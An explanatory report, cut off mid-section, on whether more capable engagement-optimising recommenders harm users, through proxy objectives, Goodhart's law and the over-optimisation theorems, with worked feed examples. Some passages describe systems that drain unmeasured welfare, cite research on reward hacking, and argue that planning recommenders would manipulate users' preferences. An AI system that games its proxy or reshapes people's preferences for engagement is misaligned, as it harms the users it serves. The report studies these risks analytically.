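# Would a more capable recommender system be worse for its users?

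## How recommender systems work, and what "more capable" means

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a very large number and ranks them for a user. Such systems fill the feeds of Instagram, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, pick the next video on YouTube and order the products in online shops. Every day, 3.6 billion people use at least one app owned by Meta, Instagram's parent company, according to the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

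Platforms can't directly observe what is good for their users, but they can observe engagement, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. So engineers build recommenders to predict and increase engagement, and the recommenders get better at it every year. Whether this leaves users better or worse off is a harder question than it looks.

### The ranking pipeline

Most large recommender systems share a basic structure, which *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes in three stages. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small subset, a ranking model scores that subset, and re-ranking adjusts the order for things like diversity, fairness and revenue. Systems narrow the items first to limit computation. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) explains that ranking models are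 bigger and slower than the models that gather candidates, so running them is practical only because few items reach that stage.

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient specimen. In August 2026 it published the code behind its main feed together with the weights that the code uses, a release that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relayed from TechCrunch. (Several commenters there pointed out that outsiders cannot check whether X actually runs the code it published.)

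When a user opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. X's own documentation gives two main sources: accounts the user follows, and a search over posts from everywhere else. One model then estimates, for each post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code with AI help, counts about sixty such predictions. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

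$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, p_a(u,i)$$

Here $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. (A few of the predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing.) The system then adjusts some scores. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, so that one account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The 50 highest-scoring posts go on to visibility checks, and 35 are shown to the user.

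Shops use similar formulas with different terms. *MetaStrategy* (2026) gives a simplified one that adds an engagement term, a transaction term and a commercial term, with weights that can change from one request to the next.

The platform then records what the user does, and engineers retrain the model on those records, so today's feed affects the data used to produce tomorrow's. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, presents this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, data trains the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see shapes their behaviour.

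### Two posts that swap places

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Social Media Today listed some of X's weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and minus 234 for a report. The example compares two posts, one with photos of a friend's hike and one with a jab about politics, using only likes and replies, with invented probabilities.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
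|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking photos | 30% | 1% | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 |
| Political jab | 6% | 3% | 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 | 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63 |

For the same user and the same posts, the photos rank first with a reply weight of 5, but the jab ranks first by a wide margin with a weight of 20. The order switches at a weight of 6. X uses both weights. JOPR reports that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other.

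The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count past reports. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer would report the hiking photos would lower the photos' score by 0.234, which is more than their entire score in the first case. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, which mistakenly treats the weights as applying to counts of reports and likes.

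### Proxy and true objective

The weighted score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that engineers build a system to maximise in place of the true objective. The true objective is user welfare, meaning how well off the user is by their own considered judgement. A system is *misaligned* when its proxy ranks some available outcomes differently from the true objective. Suppose our user would, on reflection, rather have seen the hiking photos. Then the system is misaligned with a reply weight of 20, but ranks these two posts correctly with a weight of 5.

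By this definition, almost every recommender is misaligned to some degree, because no weighted sum of sixty predictions will match anyone's considered judgement on every pair of posts.

Three studies also provide direct evidence of a gap. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard scale of 19 values from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each user's "Following" and algorithmic "For You" feeds on the same scale. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around values they chose, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement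 ranking. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first.

Stated values are an imperfect guide to welfare, because people may describe a more high-minded feed than they would enjoy. But misalignment requires only that the two rankings sometimes disagree, and posturing is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

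Stanford HAI's article goes further and claims that feeds drift away from users' real concerns as algorithms get better at interpreting behaviour. That is the claim in dispute, and the study as described does not establish it, because it compared two kinds of feed rather than a weaker and a stronger version of the same one.

The usual reason to expect the drift is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, the number of replies a post gets may be a tolerable measure of good conversation while nobody ranks posts by it. Once a platform does, the top posts are the ones that draw replies for any reason, and authors learn to write posts that provoke replies.

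Part of this is statistical. Suppose a post's score equals its real value to the user plus an independent error, and both value and error follow normal distributions around zero with the same spread. A post that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2, because on average half of the score is error. If the system searches harder and finds a post that scores 6, that post's expected value is 3. The gap between score and expected value has grown from 2 to 3, but the user gets a better post on average.

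This mild form of Goodhart's law implies that gains in the score will overstate gains in welfare, which is no reason to fear a more capable recommender. Harm would occur only with *over-optimisation*, in which pushing the proxy further lowers the true objective. That requires a further assumption about how the proxy and the true objective diverge.

### Misaligned with whom?

A feed can do what its owner wants and still fail its users. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in July 2026 that the company's revenue depends on its ability to deliver "engaging experiences" and on how effectively it makes money from that engagement. By that standard, a feed that holds attention is succeeding, even if it fails its users. Lerman calls this "functional misalignment", meaning that the systems perform as designed but optimise signals that diverge systematically from what people value.

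Whether a recommender is misaligned therefore depends on whose objective we treat as the true one. Advertisers, the people who make the posts, and everyone who has to live with the politics the feed encourages all have a stake in it. A feed could delight each of its users and still be bad for the country. This report is only about whether it is bad for its users.

### Five kinds of capability

*Capability* is how well a system achieves whatever objective it has. Platforms can raise it in at least five ways, and have pursued some more than others.

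The most familiar sense of "more capable" is more accurate prediction. In January 2026 X published a ranking system built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the system ranks by predicted engagement probabilities instead of features that engineers design by hand. In July 2026 Meta announced its largest single ranking improvement for Reels, Instagram's short videos, which raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That gives some idea of how much a single improvement adds on a mature platform. Prediction also depends on data. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different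 datasets. If so, a platform can become more capable just by recording more of what its users do.

A recommender can also search more content. The main obstacle used to be that new posts have no record of clicks on which to base predictions. Meta now uses a large language model to label every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram by topic, tone and other dimensions. Its largest ranking models can also pick out promising Reels as soon as they appear. Over half of what Instagram's Feed recommends is less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier.

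Another kind of capability is a richer model of the user. The shopping system in *MetaStrategy* combines a live estimate of the shopper's several current intentions, statistics on longer-term habits, and an ordered record of recent clicks, basket additions and purchases. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also works from sequences. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says that language models give its recommenders a deeper understanding of users' interests and goals. A richer user model usually improves prediction, so the two kinds of capability overlap, but the distinction matters because knowledge of a person has more than one use. A system that can tell when someone is bored and tired could suggest stopping, or could find the video that person is least able to resist.

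Longer planning is the least publicly documented. A system's *planning horizon* is how far into the future it counts the effects of its present choices. X's ranker has almost no planning horizon because it is designed to score each candidate post without regard to the others. Instagram has gone slightly further. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, quotes Li on a new architecture that "ranks sequences of Reels at a time". A sequence of short videos is still a very short horizon compared with the months over which a person's tastes might change. Reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error towards long-run reward) could in principle cover horizons that long.

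Finally, a platform can generate content as well as choose it. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated content, in September 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines AI-Powered System Improvements*. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* reported that media creation in the app then rose more than tenfold. By July 2026 Zuckerberg was promising "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content". Generating content removes a limit on every earlier recommender, which could never show a user anything more gripping than what somebody had already made.

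### Worse than what?

Changes in capability are easy to confuse with changes in objective. The code that the company published in March 2023 gave replies a weight of 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and the 2026 release gives them 5. Likes have a weight of 0.5 in both. Under the 2023 weights, the political jab scores 0.435 and ranks above the hiking photos, which score 0.285. Under the 2026 weights, it ranks below them. The change in objective is enough to reverse the ranking, even if the models predict no better or worse than before.

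The user would see the same swap if the reply weight stayed at 5 and the model improved instead. If the old model underestimated the user's chance of replying to the jab, and the real chance is 4%, the better model scores the jab at 0.23, above the photos at 0.20. Only this second kind of change, in which the system gets better at pursuing the same objective, bears on whether a more capable recommender would be worse for its users.

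Platforms' announcements tend not to distinguish making a system better at pursuing its objective from changing the objective. Li attributed a rise of over 4% in time spent on Reels partly to the ranking of sequences and partly to "richer watch time signals". New signals may do either or both.

"Worse" also needs a baseline, and three are in common use:

- **No recommender at all.** The user falls back on the outside option, meaning whatever he or she would do instead of using the platform.
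- **A chronological feed.** The user sees posts from followed accounts, newest first.
- **Last year's model.** The objective stays the same and only the capability differs.

The answer can depend on what the new model is compared with. If average welfare is 0 with no recommender, 10 with last year's model and 8 with this year's, then this year's model is better for users than no recommender but worse than last year's. So people who say that recommenders do a lot of good and people who say that they are getting worse may both be right.

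A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline for people who have already used the algorithmic one, because it is built from the accounts they follow, and the algorithm can influence which accounts those are. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues in which people assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. Moving people from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed.

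To judge whether greater capability makes a recommender worse for its users, we can compare it with a less capable one, such as last year's model, that has the same proxy objective. Write $W(c, V)$ for the average welfare of users under a recommender with capability $c$ and proxy objective $V$. The question is whether $W(c', V)$ is lower or higher than $W(c, V)$ when $c' > c$. Because $W$ is an average, it can rise even if a minority of users are seriously harmed.

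People in the field give three answers. The first is that users would be worse off, because a system that optimises an incomplete objective more strongly will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. The second is that users would be better off, because people mostly engage with things they value, and a system that predicts engagement more accurately will find more of those things. The third is that it depends on why the content is engaging. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a similar view in Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, where he welcomes an algorithm that finds him a new book on constitutional law but objects to one that exploits people's ignorance or behavioural biases.

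## The argument that optimising an incomplete objective harms users

A feed has limited room. Every post that a recommender shows because it will draw a reply takes the place of some other post, and the user has only so much attention to divide among them. The argument that a more capable recommender would be worse for its users starts from this scarcity:

1. A user's welfare depends on many attributes of a feed, such as how entertaining it is, how varied it is and how the user feels afterwards.
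2. The recommender's objective includes only some of these attributes.
3. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as the user's attention.
4. So a system that pursues its objective strongly enough will drain the attributes that the objective leaves out, because this frees resources for the others.
5. Past some point, the user loses more from the draining than he or she gains in exchange.
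6. A more capable recommender goes further in this direction.
7. Therefore a sufficiently capable recommender leaves its users worse off than a less capable one with the same objective.

The general idea is old. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the philosopher Sven Neth quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, says that optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the rest to extreme values. He compares this to the story of King Midas. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with incentives shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this idea to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Assuming that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation measures and that effort is finite, they prove that the unmeasured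 dimensions get no more effort than they would under the ideal allocation, and that overall quality falls short of the ideal.

A recommender that optimises an incomplete objective falls short of the ideal, but so did last year's recommender, so the shortfall is weak evidence that a more capable one would be worse for users. The argument needs a model of over-optimisation, showing how optimising the objective further could leave users worse off.

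### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the standard model of this kind. It describes the state of the world by $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. Welfare $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with each attribute if the others stay fixed.

Resources are finite, so increasing one attribute usually means reducing another. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$.

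The designer gives the system a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. Call these the named attributes and the others unnamed. The system starts at some feasible state and moves continuously through feasible states until it has pushed the proxy as high as it will go. In other words, it solves

$$\max_s \ \tilde U(s_{\text{named}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i.$$

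The model assumes nothing else about how the system gets there.

By Theorem 1, if the system settles at some state, every unnamed attribute is at its floor there. If the system settled with an unnamed attribute still above its floor, lowering that attribute slightly would reduce $C$ without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. That would leave room to raise a named attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the system could not have reached the maximum.

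The proof assumes only that the attributes left out of the objective use resources that could go to the ones it includes, not that the system is hostile to them. But this doesn't yet show that users are harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every omitted attribute at its minimum may even be optimal, depending on what the user gets in return.

### A feed with four attributes

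Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about four things: ad revenue $A$, which comes from watch time or clicks; engagement quality $B$, meaning worthwhile interactions; content diversity $C$; and community well-being $D$. (This $C$ is an attribute, not the constraint function.) Welfare is $A + B + C + D$. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is harder still, so the designers use $A + B$ as the proxy.

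Set every floor at 0 and start at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, which could be a chronological feed that is varied and pleasant but earns little. The squares already add up to 100. Suppose that the system raises $A$ and $B$ together and takes equally from $C$ and $D$. If $A = B = a$, then $C = D = \sqrt{50 - a^2}$, and welfare is

$$W(a) = 2a + 2\sqrt{50 - a^2}.$$

| State $(A, B, C, D)$ | Proxy $A + B$ | Share of possible proxy gain | Welfare |
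|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 0% | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 33% | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 66% | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 82% | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 99% | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 100% | 14.1 |

Welfare rises from 16 to a peak of 20 and then falls to about 14.1, because each further gain in engagement reduces $C$ by more than the last. At the start, $C$ falls at a rate of only a seventh of a unit per extra unit of $A$. The rate rises to one unit at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and to seven at $(7, 7, 1, 1)$. The system keeps increasing engagement because its objective does not include the loss of $C$.

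Once the proxy passes 10, each further improvement leaves users worse off than they were with last year's model. They are still better off than they were with the original chronological feed until the proxy passes 14, which is 99% of the way to the maximum. A company could therefore make its feed worse every year for a long time and still truthfully say that it is better for users than the chronological one.

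A weaker optimiser that stops early does better than one that maximises the proxy fully. Stopping at a proxy score of 6 gives welfare of 18.8, and stopping at 12 gives 19.5. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their agent maximises a proxy but incurs a penalty for straying from a baseline policy, and the size of the penalty determines how hard it optimises. No matter how little information the designer can convey about the true objective, some combination of proxy and penalty will beat the baseline. Without the penalty, the agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The proof of catastrophe relies on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes (or of different clusters of outcomes) are independent, so that knowing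 one kind of feed is good would not help in judging another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's total measures the designer's utility and includes ad revenue ($A$), which users do not receive. If we count only $B + C + D$, users start at 15 and peak at 15.8, when the proxy is only 6.3. They are back to 15 at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, the best possible state for the designer, and end at 7.1, less than half of where they started. The argument for harm is therefore stronger for users than the original example suggests.

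### Losses without limit

In the example, the loss stops at a finite amount because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. Theorem 2 covers what happens when the floors are much lower. It requires that, for any level of welfare $u$, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and give welfare of at least $u$, ignoring the floors, is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. So if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or make people worse off than $u$.

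Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can make welfare arbitrarily low. For any welfare level $u$ and any attribute the proxy omits, full optimisation will bring welfare down to $u$ or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof extends the swap from Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that there is a highest proxy score among the feasible states with welfare of at least $u$. In a state with that score, lowering the unnamed attribute slightly makes room to raise a named one, which pushes the proxy score above that maximum. If the floor is low enough to allow this swap, the system will eventually exceed the maximum too, and it can do so only in states where welfare is below $u$.

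The converse also holds. If the condition fails, an attribute can go to infinity along some path while welfare stays at or above $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that increases without limit along such a path, so fully optimising it need not push welfare below $u$.

The sum of squares cannot illustrate an unlimited loss, because $(-3)^2$ uses up as much of the limit as $3^2$, so pushing diversity below 0 leaves no more room for the proxy. An example of Neth's works better. It has two attributes, $x$ and $y$. Welfare is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. If $y$ cannot go below 0, the system raises $x$ to about 4.25, and welfare is also about 4.25. If $y$ can fall to $-100$, $x$ rises by less than 0.1, to about 4.32, while welfare falls by about 100, to about $-96$.

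A diversity of $-100$ is hard to interpret, because a feed can't be less varied than the same post repeated. Well-being can fall a long way, but a user who is miserable enough may close the app, which limits the damage. Neth objects more generally that compactness rules out any welfare function with a worst possible level, because at that level the set in question includes every state that satisfies the constraint, and those states extend downward without limit. Yet a proxy can do harm even if things can only get so bad.

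We also can't take low floors for granted. In Neth's example with floors of 0, a user who starts at $(3, 3)$ falls from 6 to 4.25, but one who starts at $(2, 2)$ rises from 4 to 4.25. The second user's feed was so poor to begin with that even a lopsided one is an improvement.

Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some unnamed attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves welfare below its starting level, without assuming infinite losses. The condition is sensible but quite demanding, and the four-attribute feed does not meet it. A feed with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.8 has welfare of 17.3, more than the initial 16. Users end up worse off in that example only because the system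 drains both diversity and well-being.

### A trade-off that does no harm

Reducing the attributes that the proxy omits to their minimum can also be best for the user. Suppose that $x$ is minutes of news and $y$ is minutes of posts from friends, with five minutes available, so $x + y \le 5$. Welfare is $x + 2y$, but the proxy counts only $y$. The numbers are Neth's, and the interpretation as minutes is added here. A system that starts at $(3, 2)$, with welfare of 7, will move to $(0, 5)$, with welfare of 10. News is then at its minimum, as Theorem 1 requires, and welfare is as high as the five minutes allow.

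Compactness fails here because a minute of friends' posts is always worth two minutes of news, however many the user has already seen. If we ignore the floor, we could keep swapping news for friends' posts and welfare would rise without limit. If the proxy had counted only news, every step would have hurt the user, and the system would have ended at $(5, 0)$ with welfare of 5. With linear trade-offs, more optimisation either always helps the user or always hurts them, depending on which attribute the designer put in the proxy.

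The rise and fall in the four-attribute feed comes from curvature, meaning that each further unit of engagement takes more to produce than the one before. It could equally come from diminishing value to the user. Real feeds surely have some of both. The tenth post in a row from the same friend is rarely as welcome as the first, and a system that has already shown the day's best arguments must search harder for another. So the linear case refutes the claim that any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm, but it is little reassurance about real feeds.

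### Are real feeds near the limit?

The system has to trade one attribute against another only when it has no slack. If the four-attribute feed starts instead at $(1, 1, 5, 5)$, where the squares add up to only 52, the system can raise $A$ and $B$ to 5 without lowering $C$ or $D$, and welfare goes from 12 to 20. Early recommenders, which often showed people things they neither wanted nor clicked on, may have had this kind of slack. The argument for harm applies more strongly to a mature system that has already made the easy improvements.

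Some evidence suggests that large recommenders are mature in this sense. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much engagement, meaning the chance that a subscriber plays anything in a given period, would fall if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. It would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with the most popular titles, and by only 4% with matrix factorisation, a standard method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. Matrix factorisation therefore delivers three-quarters of the current recommender's gain over random recommendations. We would expect such diminishing returns near a limit, but they would also appear if people had a fixed number of free evenings. The estimates also don't show whether the last 4% came at the expense of anything else.

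A randomised experiment at Spotify is more direct evidence of competition. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) compared users who received personalised podcast recommendations with a control group. Both groups' recommendations aimed only to increase podcast listening. Personalisation raised engagement but reduced the diversity of what the average individual streamed by 11.51%. (Diversity across all users rose by 5.96%, because users' listening differed more from one another's.) The model predicts this pattern for an unnamed attribute, although a fall of 12% leaves diversity far above its minimum. Narrower listening is also not always a loss, since someone who has found a favourite podcast may be glad to stop looking.

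*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes a simplified model of a platform in which a policy that takes account of users' utility comes close to the best possible utility while giving up a minuscule amount of engagement. This result is compatible with severe over-optimisation, although it may seem to suggest that engagement and welfare hardly compete. At the far end of a curved trade-off, a small reduction in the proxy can also bring a large gain in welfare. In the four-attribute feed, stepping back from the final state to $(7, 7, 1, 1)$ lowers the proxy by 1% and raises welfare by 13%. The result does mean that a platform could fix the problem with little loss of engagement if it knew what to change.

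Both theorems also require that the system can always give up a little well-being for a little engagement, but a recommender chooses whole posts, each a bundle of attributes. No such swap is available if the post most likely to keep someone reading is also the one that will do them the most good. Wang and Huang allow for this. When measured and unmeasured dimensions are correlated, effort spent on the measured ones also benefits the others, which reduces the distortion but removes it only if the correlation is perfect. A larger stock of posts offers more opportunities for a swap, and a system that generates its own content could make almost any swap. Of the kinds of capability that platforms are pursuing, generation would bring a feed closest to the conditions of the theorems.

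### Is capability the same as distance?

So far, "more capable" has meant "further along the path". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Its optimiser takes a target, a starting distribution over states of the world and a number $k$ for its power. As $k$ increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and as $k$ goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum. One such optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g$ is the target, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

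This cleanly separates capability from the objective, but the results about catastrophe concern the limit of infinite power. Platforms improve in small steps, such as Meta's 0.15% gain in Instagram sessions, and the theorems don't establish whether a step of that size falls before or after the peak.

Capability can also move the limit itself. A better model may find posts that are both more engaging and more worthwhile than anything the old model could find, so that the same half hour holds more of everything. Suppose that an improvement raises the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 128. A system that maximises $A + B$ completely now ends at $(8, 8, 0, 0)$, where welfare is 16, exactly what users had at the start. If the limit rises any further, even a feed with no diversity and no well-being is better than the one they began with. (It would still be far from the best feed available,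 which has welfare of 22.6 at a limit of 128.)

Wang and Huang treat greater capability roughly as a larger budget of effort. They conjecture that welfare rises with capability up to a threshold and may then fall, because beyond that point the system gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. They offer only a partial analysis of this conjecture.

A real improvement probably both moves the feed further along the path and pushes the limit outwards. Users lose if the movement along the path harms them more than the wider limit helps them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold the limit fixed, so their theorems can't show which effect is larger. The step from stronger optimisation to greater capability is therefore the weakest point in the argument for harm. How often stronger optimisation lowers the true objective also depends on the statistics of the proxy's errors,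 which the model leaves out.

### Naming everything

Cross and colleagues show that adding the missing attributes to the objective may not be enough, because a proxy can include every attribute and still weigh them wrongly. In some states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. If any of these states gives low welfare, there is some proxy that increases with each attribute and yet drives the system to that state.

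Suppose the designers of the four-attribute feed include all four attributes in the proxy but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The system ends at about $(9.9, 1, 1, 1)$, with welfare of 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 that users got when the proxy ignored diversity and well-being. So including sixty or so predictions in a formula, as X does, doesn't by itself protect users.

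Smaller errors in the objective matter much less. If revenue and engagement quality have only twice the weight of diversity and well-being, the system ends with welfare of 19.0 out of a possible 20. Including every attribute in the objective with roughly the right weight would remove most of the harm in this example. Cross and colleagues also stress that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose them.

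### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the list will stay incomplete and propose two other ways to keep a powerful optimiser useful.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the unnamed attributes, here diversity and well-being. If the proxy weighs the named attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in welfare, because nothing else has changed. The remedy assumes that a system can hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed or measured, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. It can also prevent gains in welfare. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ the feed has no slack, so a recommender under this rule could do nothing, and users' welfare would stay at 16 when 20 was possible.

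The designer can **update the proxy often**. At regular intervals, the designer checks the state of the world and either issues a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. The proxy should include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the welfare gained per unit of resources spent on them. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ these are revenue and engagement quality, so $A + B$ is the right proxy at first. It stops being right at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, where all four sensitivities are equal.

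This remedy assumes that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an unnamed attribute only when doing so improves a named one. Without that assumption, the system might greatly reduce diversity for a negligible gain in clicks, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. The designer must also know the sensitivity of every attribute. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would hardly have needed a proxy.

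The system must also move slowly between updates, or they will come too late to help. If the feed is at $a = 4$ at one review, welfare is 19.7 and the proxy is still sound. If it has reached $a = 7$ by the next, welfare is down to 16 and the designer has missed the peak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an efficient system brings steady improvement if it moves slowly enough between reviews, at least until the most important attributes become equally sensitive. Someone must therefore control the pace, and the harm must show up soon enough for the designer to notice it at a review.

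Holding unnamed attributes constant while updating the objective frequently works even better. At each review, the designer names only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the system holds the rest constant. In the example, it first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then trades well-being for engagement quality until both are at 5, reaching the best possible feed in two steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to an optimum, but it relies on the assumptions of both methods.

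Neth suggests a more modest approach called "chill optimization". The designer needs to know only whether welfare is rising or falling, and stops the system when welfare starts to fall. Marklund and colleagues also list early stopping among their remedies, along with keeping a system close to a baseline policy, but they note that a restrained system can also do less good.

Even the direction of a change in users' welfare is hard to determine. A feed's effects may take months to appear, and people may feel worse because of an election or a bad winter rather than the recommender. Engagement figures alone can't show that welfare is falling. In the four-attribute feed, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while welfare falls from 20 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see only improvement.

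## The argument that recommenders that plan ahead would change their users

In the four-attribute feed, recommendations don't affect what users want. But real people's tastes change, partly in response to what they watch and read. A *preference shift* is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants. A system rewarded for engagement next month as well as today can earn more reward by shifting a user's preferences so that the user is easier to engage.

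Planning ahead may differ in kind from better prediction. Even a perfect predictor of clicks can only find what users, as they are today, are most likely to click. A system that plans ahead can get more clicks than that by changing the users.

### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows someone one video today and one tomorrow. The user likes woodworking and clicks on woodworking videos half the time. The platform also carries endless coverage of a feud between two celebrities. The user has a 40% chance of clicking on that today, but anyone who has seen one instalment wants to know what happened next, so the chance tomorrow would be 80%. (For simplicity, merely seeing the title has this effect, and the user's interest in woodworking never changes.)

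| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Woodworking | Woodworking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Woodworking | Feud | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Woodworking | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Feud | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A ranker that maximises the next click shows woodworking, because its click probability is 50% and the feud's is 40%, and faces the same choice tomorrow. A reinforcement learner that maximises clicks over both days shows the feud on both. Both systems predict the click probabilities exactly, so they choose differently because of what they maximise rather than how well they predict.

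More generally, let $\theta_t$ stand for the user's tastes at step $t$ and $p(i, \theta)$ for the chance that a user with tastes $\theta$ clicks on item $i$. The planner maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \, p(i_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, i_t),$$

where $f$ describes how tastes respond to each item, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future clicks count. The short-sighted ranker has $\gamma = 0$. In the example, showing the feud first pays when $0.4 + 0.8\gamma > 0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, which means $\gamma > 1/3$. The system doesn't need to know $f$, or to have any concept of taste. Trial and error can reveal that some sequences earn more clicks than others.

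A longer planning horizon makes even tiny shifts worthwhile. Recommending the feud loses the system a tenth of a click today. If a hundred recommendations follow and all of them count fully, the system makes up that loss as long as the shift raises the click rate on each by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

None of this yet shows that the user is worse off. Someone who would, on reflection, rather never have heard of the feud has lost something. But if we replaced the feud with jazz, which many people enjoy only once they are used to it, and kept every number the same, the planner would introduce the user to jazz and the short-sighted ranker never would. A system that counts only clicks treats the two cases alike.

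### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell made the best-known version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) quotes the central passage, which concerns a platform that maximises click-through, the probability that users click on the items it presents. Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present items that the user likes to click on. The platform can then supply items that the user is likely to click on. In Russell's view, people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push people towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

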